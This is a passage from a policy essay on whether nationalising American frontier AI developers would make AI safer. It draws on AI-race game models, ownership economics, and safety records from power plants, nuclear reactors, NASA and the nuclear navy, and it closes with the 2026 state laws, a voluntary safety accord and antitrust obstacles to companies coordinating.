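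| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American companies | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Merger doubles the lead and raises enmity to 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Merger doubles the lead and raises enmity only to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Merger triples the lead and raises enmity to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| China responds with its own merger, which cuts the lead back to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
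| Merger doubles the lead, and an agreement with China cuts enmity to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

A merger makes the leader safer only if it raises the lead by a larger factor than it raises enmity. Here enmity rises by a factor of 2.5, so the lead would have to exceed 0.25. If the lead only doubles, enmity has to stay below 0.8.

All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers partly because joint projects build trust and so reduce enmity. A merger between American and Chinese developers might do that, but a merger of only American developers to compete with China probably would not.

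The model assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, which is a serious weakness if the loser can also cause an accident. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also considered their opponent's previous choice. The result suggests that a longer American lead could make the American project more careful and its Chinese rival less careful, although participants in a game are a poor guide to how the Chinese leadership would behave.

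### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They grant two assumptions that people like Aschenbrenner make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that if both are true, racing is far too dangerous.

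If superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, Beijing would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Better security would stop China from keeping pace by stealing the project's work, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner thinks securing the models would give the US a safe lead, whereas Katzke and Futerman think it could provoke a war.

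An American project that avoided war could still lose control of its AI system. A military advantage is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for other countries to catch up, and such rapid progress would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. If the project did keep control, it would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

Supporters of a race might accept all this and still say that the United States has no choice, because China will go ahead anyway. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this reasoning with an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, which is an enmity of 1 in the race model, it will build.

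They reply that the choice is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Write *p* for the chance that the other state is holding back:

- Holding back is worth 10*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*.
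- Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

On these numbers, inspections would not need to be very reliable, because each state would hold back if it were at least 12% confident that the other was doing the same.

The result depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for a state that races alone. If that payoff were 9, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would not race before holding back itself. Above 10, racing is better however much each side trusts the other, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An American president who expected to win, keep control of the AI and preserve democracy might well put the payoff above 10. Katzke and Futerman would say that such a president had misjudged the dangers, but the president's judgement decides whether the country races.

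*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where two companies choose their speed of development at every moment. When the danger is neither very low nor very high, racing and holding back are both stable outcomes. More danger, faster progress on safety and greater patience all favour holding back, but even very fast progress on safety doesn't rule out a race. A state owner might be more patient than a company that needs revenue next quarter, but it might not be if the president wanted results before the next election.

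Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because satellites can see large data centres and because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. They concede that inspections could become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites. The second reason looks weak in late 2026, because the companies working towards superintelligence sell their leading models to the public. Vaynman and Volpe, whose earlier research Katzke and Futerman use, are less hopeful in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into military and economic secrets.

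The assumption that AGI would give one country a decisive advantage may also be wrong. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that AGI would neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. If so, China would have little to gain from bombing American data centres, and the United States would have less reason to race. But Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government project named after the atomic bomb could frighten Beijing even if Fearon is right.

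### How close is China?

The size of the American lead limits how long a nationalised developer could pause without falling behind. Most public estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind. The gap is wider for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

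These figures leave out models that American companies have not released, so the real lead may be longer. But the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example would use up almost all of a 93-day lead. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have used about 15% of it.

*Information Hazards in AI Races* refines Armstrong and colleagues' finding that openness about capabilities raises the risk. It finds that states or companies compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. Public rankings that show a three-month gap could have either effect, depending on whether governments consider that gap large.

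Open weights also limit what nationalisation could achieve, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. If a dangerous ability appears in open-weight models about six months after it appears in closed ones, a takeover of American developers would allow about six months to prepare defences. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The Cairo Review adds that government restrictions on American models could speed this up, because foreign customers would value a Chinese model that Washington cannot switch off.

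China has not nationalised its leading AI developers. According to The Cairo Review, the government steers them through cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. It needs formal ownership less than Washington does because it already has these powers. It also has reason to avoid a takeover, because a state-run laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to chips.

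A serious AI accident, a war over Taiwan, or an indispensable developer refusing to follow instructions could change Beijing's mind. The Cairo Review suggests that another trigger may be the most important: evidence that American developers had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, it expects China to begin with tighter licensing and compulsory government access. But an American takeover announced in the name of superintelligence would come close to that trigger, and could lead to the Chinese merger that cuts the leader's safety to 0.1 in the table.

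Each country also tends to see the other's AI companies as part of the other's military. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China. It finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are as deeply involved with China's armed forces. Nationalising the American companies would confirm Chinese analysts' existing suspicion that they are part of the American military.

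### Would nationalisation lose the race?

In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (The Free Press, 15 March 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen opposes nationalisation because he thinks it would hand the lead to America's competitors. According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he accepts that the atomic bomb was built under top-down control, but argues that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. He also argues that governments have a poor record with advanced software and would struggle to match the pay of top researchers.

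China's example supports him in part. The Chinese government has ample power to seize its AI developers but has left them in private hands, apparently because it fears slowing them down. But it also directs those companies heavily, so the example is a better argument against state ownership than against state control.

People who support nationalisation for safety reasons may not mind if it slows AI down, since that is partly what they want. Cowen's objection still matters to them because of China. If nationalisation delayed the American project by four months and its lead was three months, a Chinese developer would take the lead, and that developer's precautions would then matter most. An American slowdown makes the world safer if China slows down too, if the American lead is longer than the delay, or if Chinese developers would be at least as careful as American ones.

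### Caution or military advantage?

A government has one clear advantage over private shareholders as an owner: it has reason to care about harm to its citizens, though much less reason to care about harm to people in other countries. In the invented example of the $1 trillion company, the owners would accept any risk of catastrophe below about 17%, while the world as a whole should accept no more than about 0.9%. If a quarter of the $20 trillion of harm to others fell on Americans, roughly their share of the world economy, a US government that counted only American losses would accept a risk of up to about 3%. That is far more careful than the shareholders, but the government would still approve a release with a 2% risk, which the world as a whole should refuse.

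That calculation leaves out military advantage, which would make a government more willing to take the risk. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Lawfare quotes it, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic set the conditions that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have dropped both conditions.

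Cowen, who wants the United States to stay ahead, shares some of this concern. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI could become "the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as an example of the harm the United States can do, and thinks it might behave worse if unconstrained.

The government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June are some evidence of official caution, but they limited other people's use of the model. That month, according to The Cairo Review, reports suggested that the NSA was using Anthropic's more capable Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A state owner with those priorities could keep dangerous models from the public while building more powerful ones for itself as fast as possible.

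## Are dangerous technologies safer in state hands?

If the US government owned OpenAI and sincerely wanted it to put safety ahead of speed, the government would still depend on the people running the laboratory, and could not tell them in advance everything they should do. Officials can order a developer to test each model for hacking skill, but they cannot list the dangers of a model that nobody has built yet.

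Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, analyse when a government should run a public service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so, using prisons as their main example. A contract can specify how many meals a prisoner gets, but specifying exactly when a guard may use force is much harder. In their model, the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, so ownership matters most where quality is hardest to specify.

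### What the owner decides

The person who runs the service can put effort into two kinds of change that the contract doesn't cover: cutting costs, which also lowers quality, and improving quality.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval and keep the savings, while the public bears the resulting loss of quality. The owner profits from an improvement only if the government agrees to pay more for it, and in the model the two sides split that gain equally.

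A public manager needs the government's permission for either change. The manager and the government bargain over the net benefit, so the manager has to take any loss of quality into account but gets at most half of the gain. The share is smaller if the government could take the manager's idea and hire someone else to carry it out. It equals λ/2, where λ is the fraction of the benefit that depends on this particular manager.

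| | Share of the savings from a cost cut | Share of the harm from a cost cut | Share of the gain from an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private owner | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Public manager | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

Suppose an AI laboratory could save $10 million by dropping a safety check, but this would cause $30 million in expected harm to the public, and reorganising the work would cost whoever runs the laboratory $1 million in effort. A private owner gains $9 million and drops the check, although society loses $21 million. A public manager would bear a share of the $20 million by which the harm exceeds the saving, and so keeps the check.

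Suppose that $10 million of effort would produce a better way of testing models, worth $30 million to the public. A private owner would get $15 million of that and would do the work. A public manager with a λ of 1/2 would get only $7.5 million and would not do it.

Private owners cut costs too much, and public managers have little incentive to improve anything. Public ownership is better when cost cuts do a lot of damage and either improvements matter little or public managers have good reasons to pursue them.

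Cost cuts at a frontier AI developer could do enormous damage. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, though they add that the opposite case is easy to analyse. Cuts whose harm exceeds the savings are the important case for catastrophic risk, and that case favours state ownership. But improvements also matter a great deal, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe. Hart and colleagues' model therefore predicts that a state laboratory would be better at maintaining known precautions and worse at inventing new ones.

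The private advantage in inventing precautions may be smaller for AI than for prisons. In Hart and colleagues' model, a prison company gets half the value of an improvement because the government is its customer. OpenAI's customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers, so the company could get almost none of the value of a precaution, except where the same research also improves the product. Competition doesn't help much, because in the model it gives private suppliers good incentives only if customers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues doubt that hospital patients can. Chatbot users notice when a chatbot lies to them, but they can't tell how likely its successor is to escape human control.

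All this assumes that the government wants what the public wants. The public manager keeps the safety check only because the government counts the $30 million of harm, and a government intent on beating China might not. Hart and colleagues also consider corruption, which weakens the case for private provision because officials can sell contracts for bribes, and patronage, which weakens the case for public provision because officials can reward their supporters with jobs in a state enterprise. Governments can also apply political pressure over jobs at companies they don't own. The R Street Institute gives the example of the Trump administration, which used its special stake in US Steel to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

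Economists also disagree about why public managers have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues assume that they are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes the problem to soft budgets, meaning that a government tends to cover its own enterprise's overspending. Giving scientists at a state laboratory secure posts could lead to better safety research if Hart and colleagues are right, but might make little difference if soft budgets are the cause.

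Hart and colleagues' economic model distinguishes making a weapon from controlling it. They favour private weapons makers, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters. They would not let a private company control nuclear weapons, since it could withhold them in an emergency or even threaten the country with them. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but it might have to wait for a company to break its contract, by which time it could be too late. A missile maker hands over the missile, whereas a frontier developer designs an AI model and then keeps the weights and runs the model itself, so it is both maker and controller.

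The article's prison evidence is thin, but it fits the theory. Over 15 months, a privately run prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state-run prisons. Guards at the private prison used force 30 times, compared with 4 and 6 times at the other two. The state still rated all three prisons highly and thought differences in reporting might explain part of the gap.

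### Who breaks the rules more often?

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, found that public power plants pollute illegally more often than private ones, the opposite of what we would expect if state ownership made managers more careful about harm to others. They compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same federal laws. Their air-pollution data cover 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public) from 2000 to 2011. Their drinking-water data cover 4,277 utilities (89% public) from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for each facility's size and past record, its county's income and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

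| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | About 9% more likely |
| A serious or persistent breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20% more likely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health standards | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| A fine after a clean-air breach | About 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking-water breach | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

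Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A private company can often pass the cost of a new filter to its customers, but the head of a city water department has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. Penalties also have less force against a public body. A fine takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can't realistically threaten to close a town's only water supplier.

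Public bodies can also ask politicians to overrule the regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental law to build the Tellico Dam. After losing a series of administrative rulings and court cases, it won an exemption from Congress. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had already concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

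The differences are modest, and some are not robust. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of facility to the clean-air data, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Cities and counties owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, and the federal government only 15. A federal AI laboratory funded by Congress would have little in common with a town that can't afford a new treatment plant. The study also counts routine violations, which may be weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

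The enforcement problem applies more closely to nationalised AI developers than the budget problem does. Konisky and Teodoro remark that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. A federal regulator that wanted to stop a training run at a nationalised OpenAI would be in a similar position, and the president might want the run to continue.

### Reactors that went to market

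Around 2001, electric utilities whose prices the state regulated sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that had to compete in wholesale power markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not.

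Hausman found that safety had not worsened after the reactors were sold and had probably improved. The reactors that were sold had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. She cites other research showing that they also produced over 40 billion more kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Her explanation is that a plant in a competitive market loses a lot of money whenever a fault shuts it down, so its owner has a strong reason to maintain it well. A utility with regulated prices could recover its costs from customers, so it had less to lose.

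The apparent improvement in safety after the sales may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects problems in the data and methods of earlier studies and finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. That effect is not statistically significant if 2008 and 2009 are excluded. These studies still provide no evidence that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

Hausman's study mostly compares private companies that face market prices with private companies that don't. It doesn't compare private ownership with state ownership, because private investors owned most of the so-called public utilities that had reactors. Her results count against the belief that a stronger profit motive always makes a dangerous plant less safe. They also give a weaker hint about state ownership, because a state enterprise resembles the old utilities in that it can usually recover its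 costs whether or not it runs well.

Reactor owners have a financial reason to keep their plants safe, because minor faults stop a reactor from earning money. An AI model with a dangerous flaw may keep earning money until someone exploits the flaw. The reactors' owners also faced a regulator that could close an unsafe plant. Hausman stresses that her result might not hold without such a regulator, and frontier AI developers have no comparable one.

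She lists other limits too. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so she has to assume that it rises and falls with smaller incidents. Owners don't bear the full cost of a meltdown because their liability is limited, like that of the shareholders in the invented $1 trillion company. An owner who expects to close a plant soon might also skip repairs, and an AI developer running out of money could act similarly.

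### Hurry without a rival

The space shuttle is the best-documented case of a government programme that let its schedule override safety. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. During Columbia's last flight, they turned down requests for pictures of the damage because they had already decided it wasn't dangerous.

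NASA had no competitor racing it to fly a shuttle, but it was under pressure from tight budgets and the timetable for building the International Space Station. Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003) reports that the board blamed, among other things, a rush to meet "self-imposed deadlines". The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote much of the board's chapter on the parallels with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports her view that decisions by elected politicians and NASA's managers combined to produce both disasters. This counts against the control rationale, which expects a developer without competitors to take its time.

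NASA also failed to act fully on a warning. The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster told the agency to set up an independent safety office. NASA created a headquarters office within months, but gave its head no direct authority over safety work across the agency. In 1990 congressional auditors found that safety staff at NASA's field centres still got most of their funding from the projects they were supposed to check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same arrangement 13 years later.

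In 1996 NASA began to hand most shuttle operations, along with much of the responsibility for safety, to a single contractor, and it dropped tens of thousands of government inspections. These changes probably made the shuttle less safe, and a defender of state ownership could blame private contractors for the Columbia disaster. But the government chose this arrangement to save money, and Challenger had exploded ten years before the contract.

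Weapons programmes have sacrificed safety more deliberately. At Hanford, in Washington state, the US government and its contractors produced plutonium for nuclear bombs and put off deciding what to do with the waste. Hanford's underground tanks still hold more than 50 million gallons of it. In December 1949 the site released a cloud of radioactive iodine as a secret experiment, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986. In the Soviet Union, the state designed, built, ran and inspected its own reactors. Tests in 1983 showed that the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. The designers had still not fixed the fault in April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

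These cases show that state ownership does not guarantee caution, but not that it makes accidents more likely, because anyone can pick a list of disasters to suit either side. Private companies owned the reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and a private company's subsidiary ran the chemical plant at Bhopal. Governments also tend to take on the most dangerous work, such as making plutonium or sending people into space, so they would have bad accidents however careful they were. Secrecy biases the list the other way by keeping some state accidents off it. The Soviet government hid a huge 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals for about three decades, which a listed company could hardly have done.

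### The nuclear navy

The American government has also run one of the safest nuclear programmes in the world. The Columbia board reported that by 2003 the US Navy's ships and submarines had completed more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. Naval Reactors, a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy, controls everything from the design of these reactors to the disposal of their waste.

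The board was looking for lessons for NASA, and it attributes the Navy's record to particular habits and rules:

- The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years.
- Leaders encourage staff to voice disagreement and bad news, and if nobody disagrees, management has to examine the matter critically itself.
- Contractors base their written recommendations on technical need, without steering from headquarters, and independent experts review them.
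- The people who set the technical requirements do not answer to managers who worry about costs and deadlines, and only they can waive a requirement.
- By 2003, more than 5,000 of the programme's staff had taken a course on the Challenger accident.

SUBSAFE, a separate Navy programme that protects submarines against flooding, works in a similar way. The Navy created it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. An independent group checks each submarine against the requirements. The board found the programme relatively immune to budget pressure. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that the Navy had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem since then.

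Since the same government ran both the Navy and NASA, ownership can't explain the difference between them. The board thought independent technical authority could explain it, and cited rocket launch figures in support. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that faces no cost or schedule pressure, checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how new the rockets were, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

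Naval Reactors is an encouraging precedent because it kept its standards through the Cold War, so military competition does not have to make a state programme careless. But the Navy had advantages that an AI laboratory would lack. It built similar reactors for decades and could learn from them, while frontier models change every few months. Engineers also know what a reactor accident is and roughly how one starts. Finally, a submarine's crew lives a few metres from the reactor, so the Navy bears much of the harm from its own mistakes.

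### A regulator with something to promote

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* explains, made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing rules strict enough to hold back the industry's growth. It spent most of its money and attention on building nuclear weapons and promoting nuclear power.

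During the 1960s a growing number of critics said that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety and power plant siting. The AEC had tried to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different location in 1963, but the same commissioners stayed in charge of both jobs, and the congressional committee overseeing them largely shared their enthusiasm for nuclear power. Much of the pressure for change came from outside. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how environmentalists, consumer advocates and local politicians challenged the industry in the 1970s.

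In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) itself asked for its functions to be separated by law. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), by official historians of the AEC's two successor agencies, in October 1974 President Ford signed the law that broke up the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in January 1975. Research and weapons went to a second agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

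Some people want to copy the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and private companies operating it. An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop calls the AEC a cautionary tale because the agency put nuclear weapons ahead of cheap electricity. The piece is about innovation, and its suggestion that nuclear power could have become almost free is hard to believe. But the priorities it describes should also worry people who want nationalisation to make AI safer.

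A government that nationalised OpenAI would also have a greater conflict of interest than the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had over civilian power. The AEC promoted reactors that mostly belonged to private utilities, so it could in principle refuse a licence without losing its own investment. If the government refused a licence to an OpenAI it owned, it would delay its own product and perhaps its own weapon. A government with a minority stake in a company it regulates would have a milder conflict.

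Breaking up the AEC in 1975 gave the private nuclear industry an independent regulator, the NRC, which licensed and inspected commercial reactors, but left most of the state-owned industry without one. The Department of Energy went on setting most of the safety rules for its own weapons plants, including Hanford.

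## Could regulation or a public competitor do the same job?

An independent regulator has overseen America's commercial nuclear reactors since 1975 without the government owning them. Something similar might work for AI. State ownership is justified only if a nationalised OpenAI would be safer than a private OpenAI under strict rules, or than whatever else the government could do instead, as well as safer than OpenAI is today. The test for each alternative is whether it corrects the externality, the race between companies, or both.

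### How a minimum standard works

Suppose two equally advanced companies can each either test a new model for six months or release it at once. The table shows one company's profit in billions of dollars, using invented figures.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 90 | 30 |
| Company releases at once | 150 | 100 |

The company earns $60 billion more by releasing immediately if its rival tests, and $70 billion more if the rival doesn't. So both release immediately, even though testing would cost each only $10 billion if both did it.

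A law could make the tests compulsory. A company gains at most $70 billion by skipping them, so testing is the better choice if the average penalty for skipping is higher than that. If the regulator catches only half of violations, the fine has to exceed $140 billion, and no AI law allows a fine close to that size. A power to block the release works better, because it stops the company from profiting from an untested model.

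Under the law, neither company falls behind by testing, so competition no longer discourages this precaution. The law can also correct the externality if officials base the standard on the harm to everyone. In the earlier example of the $1 trillion company, a regulator could require the $50 billion of tests that were worth $212 billion to society but that even a monopolist would refuse to pay for.

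A minimum standard also changes the result in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.2. If the law sets a minimum of 0.7, the runner-up can't overtake by cutting its precautions below that level. The leader can then raise its own safety level to 0.8, the minimum plus its lead, and still win, which reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%.

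If the law binds only American companies and the runner-up is Chinese, the Chinese developer wins with a safety level just below 0.6. The chance of disaster is then about 40%, still half what it was, but the United States loses the race. A nationalised American developer that took the same precautions would also lose.

### What regulators don't know

All this assumes that the regulator can tell how dangerous a model is. In the trillion-dollar example, society was better off without the release if the risk was above about 0.9%. If the company's researchers put the risk at 2% but the regulator believes it is 0.5%, the regulator will approve the release.

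The problem is worse for AI than for most products because the company may not know either. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Governments have therefore used the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for danger, often with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials can apply such a threshold before training starts, and it spares small companies. But it works less well if developers can make models more capable without more computation, and OpenAI already says it can improve a model without a big new training run.

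Belfield suggests building on simple reporting duties in four areas:

- **Training.** A developer would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually need permission.
- **Security.** Rules against the theft of models would become stricter as the models became more capable.
- **Data centres.** Auditors would look for secret training runs, for example by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies late may be busy with a run that nobody reported.
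- **Release.** Independent testers would examine each model, and the regulator could demand more safeguards or refuse permission.

Companies that refused to take part could not buy advanced chips in large numbers.

Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe helps when regulators know too little, because the regulators' uncertainty then tends to delay a release rather than allow it. But someone in government still has to judge the company's argument. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the government to hire its own AI experts, partly so that it can assess private systems more accurately. The government would still need these experts if it owned the company, because nationalisation would not make safety arguments easier for ministers to follow.

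A common rule can help companies take precautions they would avoid on their own, such as stronger security against theft. In 2024, according to Belfield, no developer had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which is roughly enough to stop criminal gangs. Keeping out foreign intelligence services might require intrusive vetting, windowless offices and a ban on personal phones. A company that did all this alone would lose researchers to its rivals. American law also stops employers from turning away non-citizens unless the government requires it. Belfield therefore doubts that any company will reach the top levels unless the government both compels and helps its competitors to do the same.

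### The rules so far

State legislatures have passed the main binding American rules on catastrophic risk. The details here come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
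| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 |

None of these duties is a minimum standard like the compulsory tests in the example. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and can write weak ones. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, while a company could gain $70 billion by skipping the tests.

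The laws do more to inform regulators. An incident report shows officials which safeguards failed, and an employee with legal protection can tell them that the company's own researchers put the risk at 2%. These laws could make it easier to introduce a binding standard later, because officials need such information to decide where to set it.

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 the White House and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check the monitoring again, and have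 an independent committee of its board oversee everyone involved.

The companies agreed deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

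An outside auditor is better than a company's own word, but the auditor will check whether the company's controls work, and the company decides what those controls should achieve. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. A company that keeps its promise can still lose business to one that breaks it, or to one that never signed, such as Amazon or Microsoft.

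The administration has avoided binding rules partly because of the race with China. Newsday reports that Trump postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a policy similar to June's voluntary vetting of new models could weaken America's technological lead. This reluctance also undermines the case for nationalisation, since a president who won't make a month of testing compulsory is unlikely to order a nationalised OpenAI to wait six months. If Congress were prepared to buy the companies for the sake of safety, it could also pass a binding standard for far less money.

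Public enterprises lobby too, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did over the Tellico Dam. That counts against one argument supporters might make for nationalisation, which is that it would stop companies from lobbying year after year to weaken the standard.

### Why companies can't just agree

Each of the two companies in the example would earn more by releasing immediately, but both might prefer to test first if each could trust the other to do the same. American antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to wait. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay new products may well count as one. A safety motive is not necessarily a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competing on price because competition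 would lead to unsafe buildings.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and work harder on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). They accept that a company may slow down alone. They also don't object to companies asking the government for rules (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026).

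The plaintiffs will have to prove that these public statements amounted to an agreement. But even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior staff at several developers, who acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement is evidence that developers are racing each other, although the plaintiffs use it as evidence of a conspiracy.

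Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

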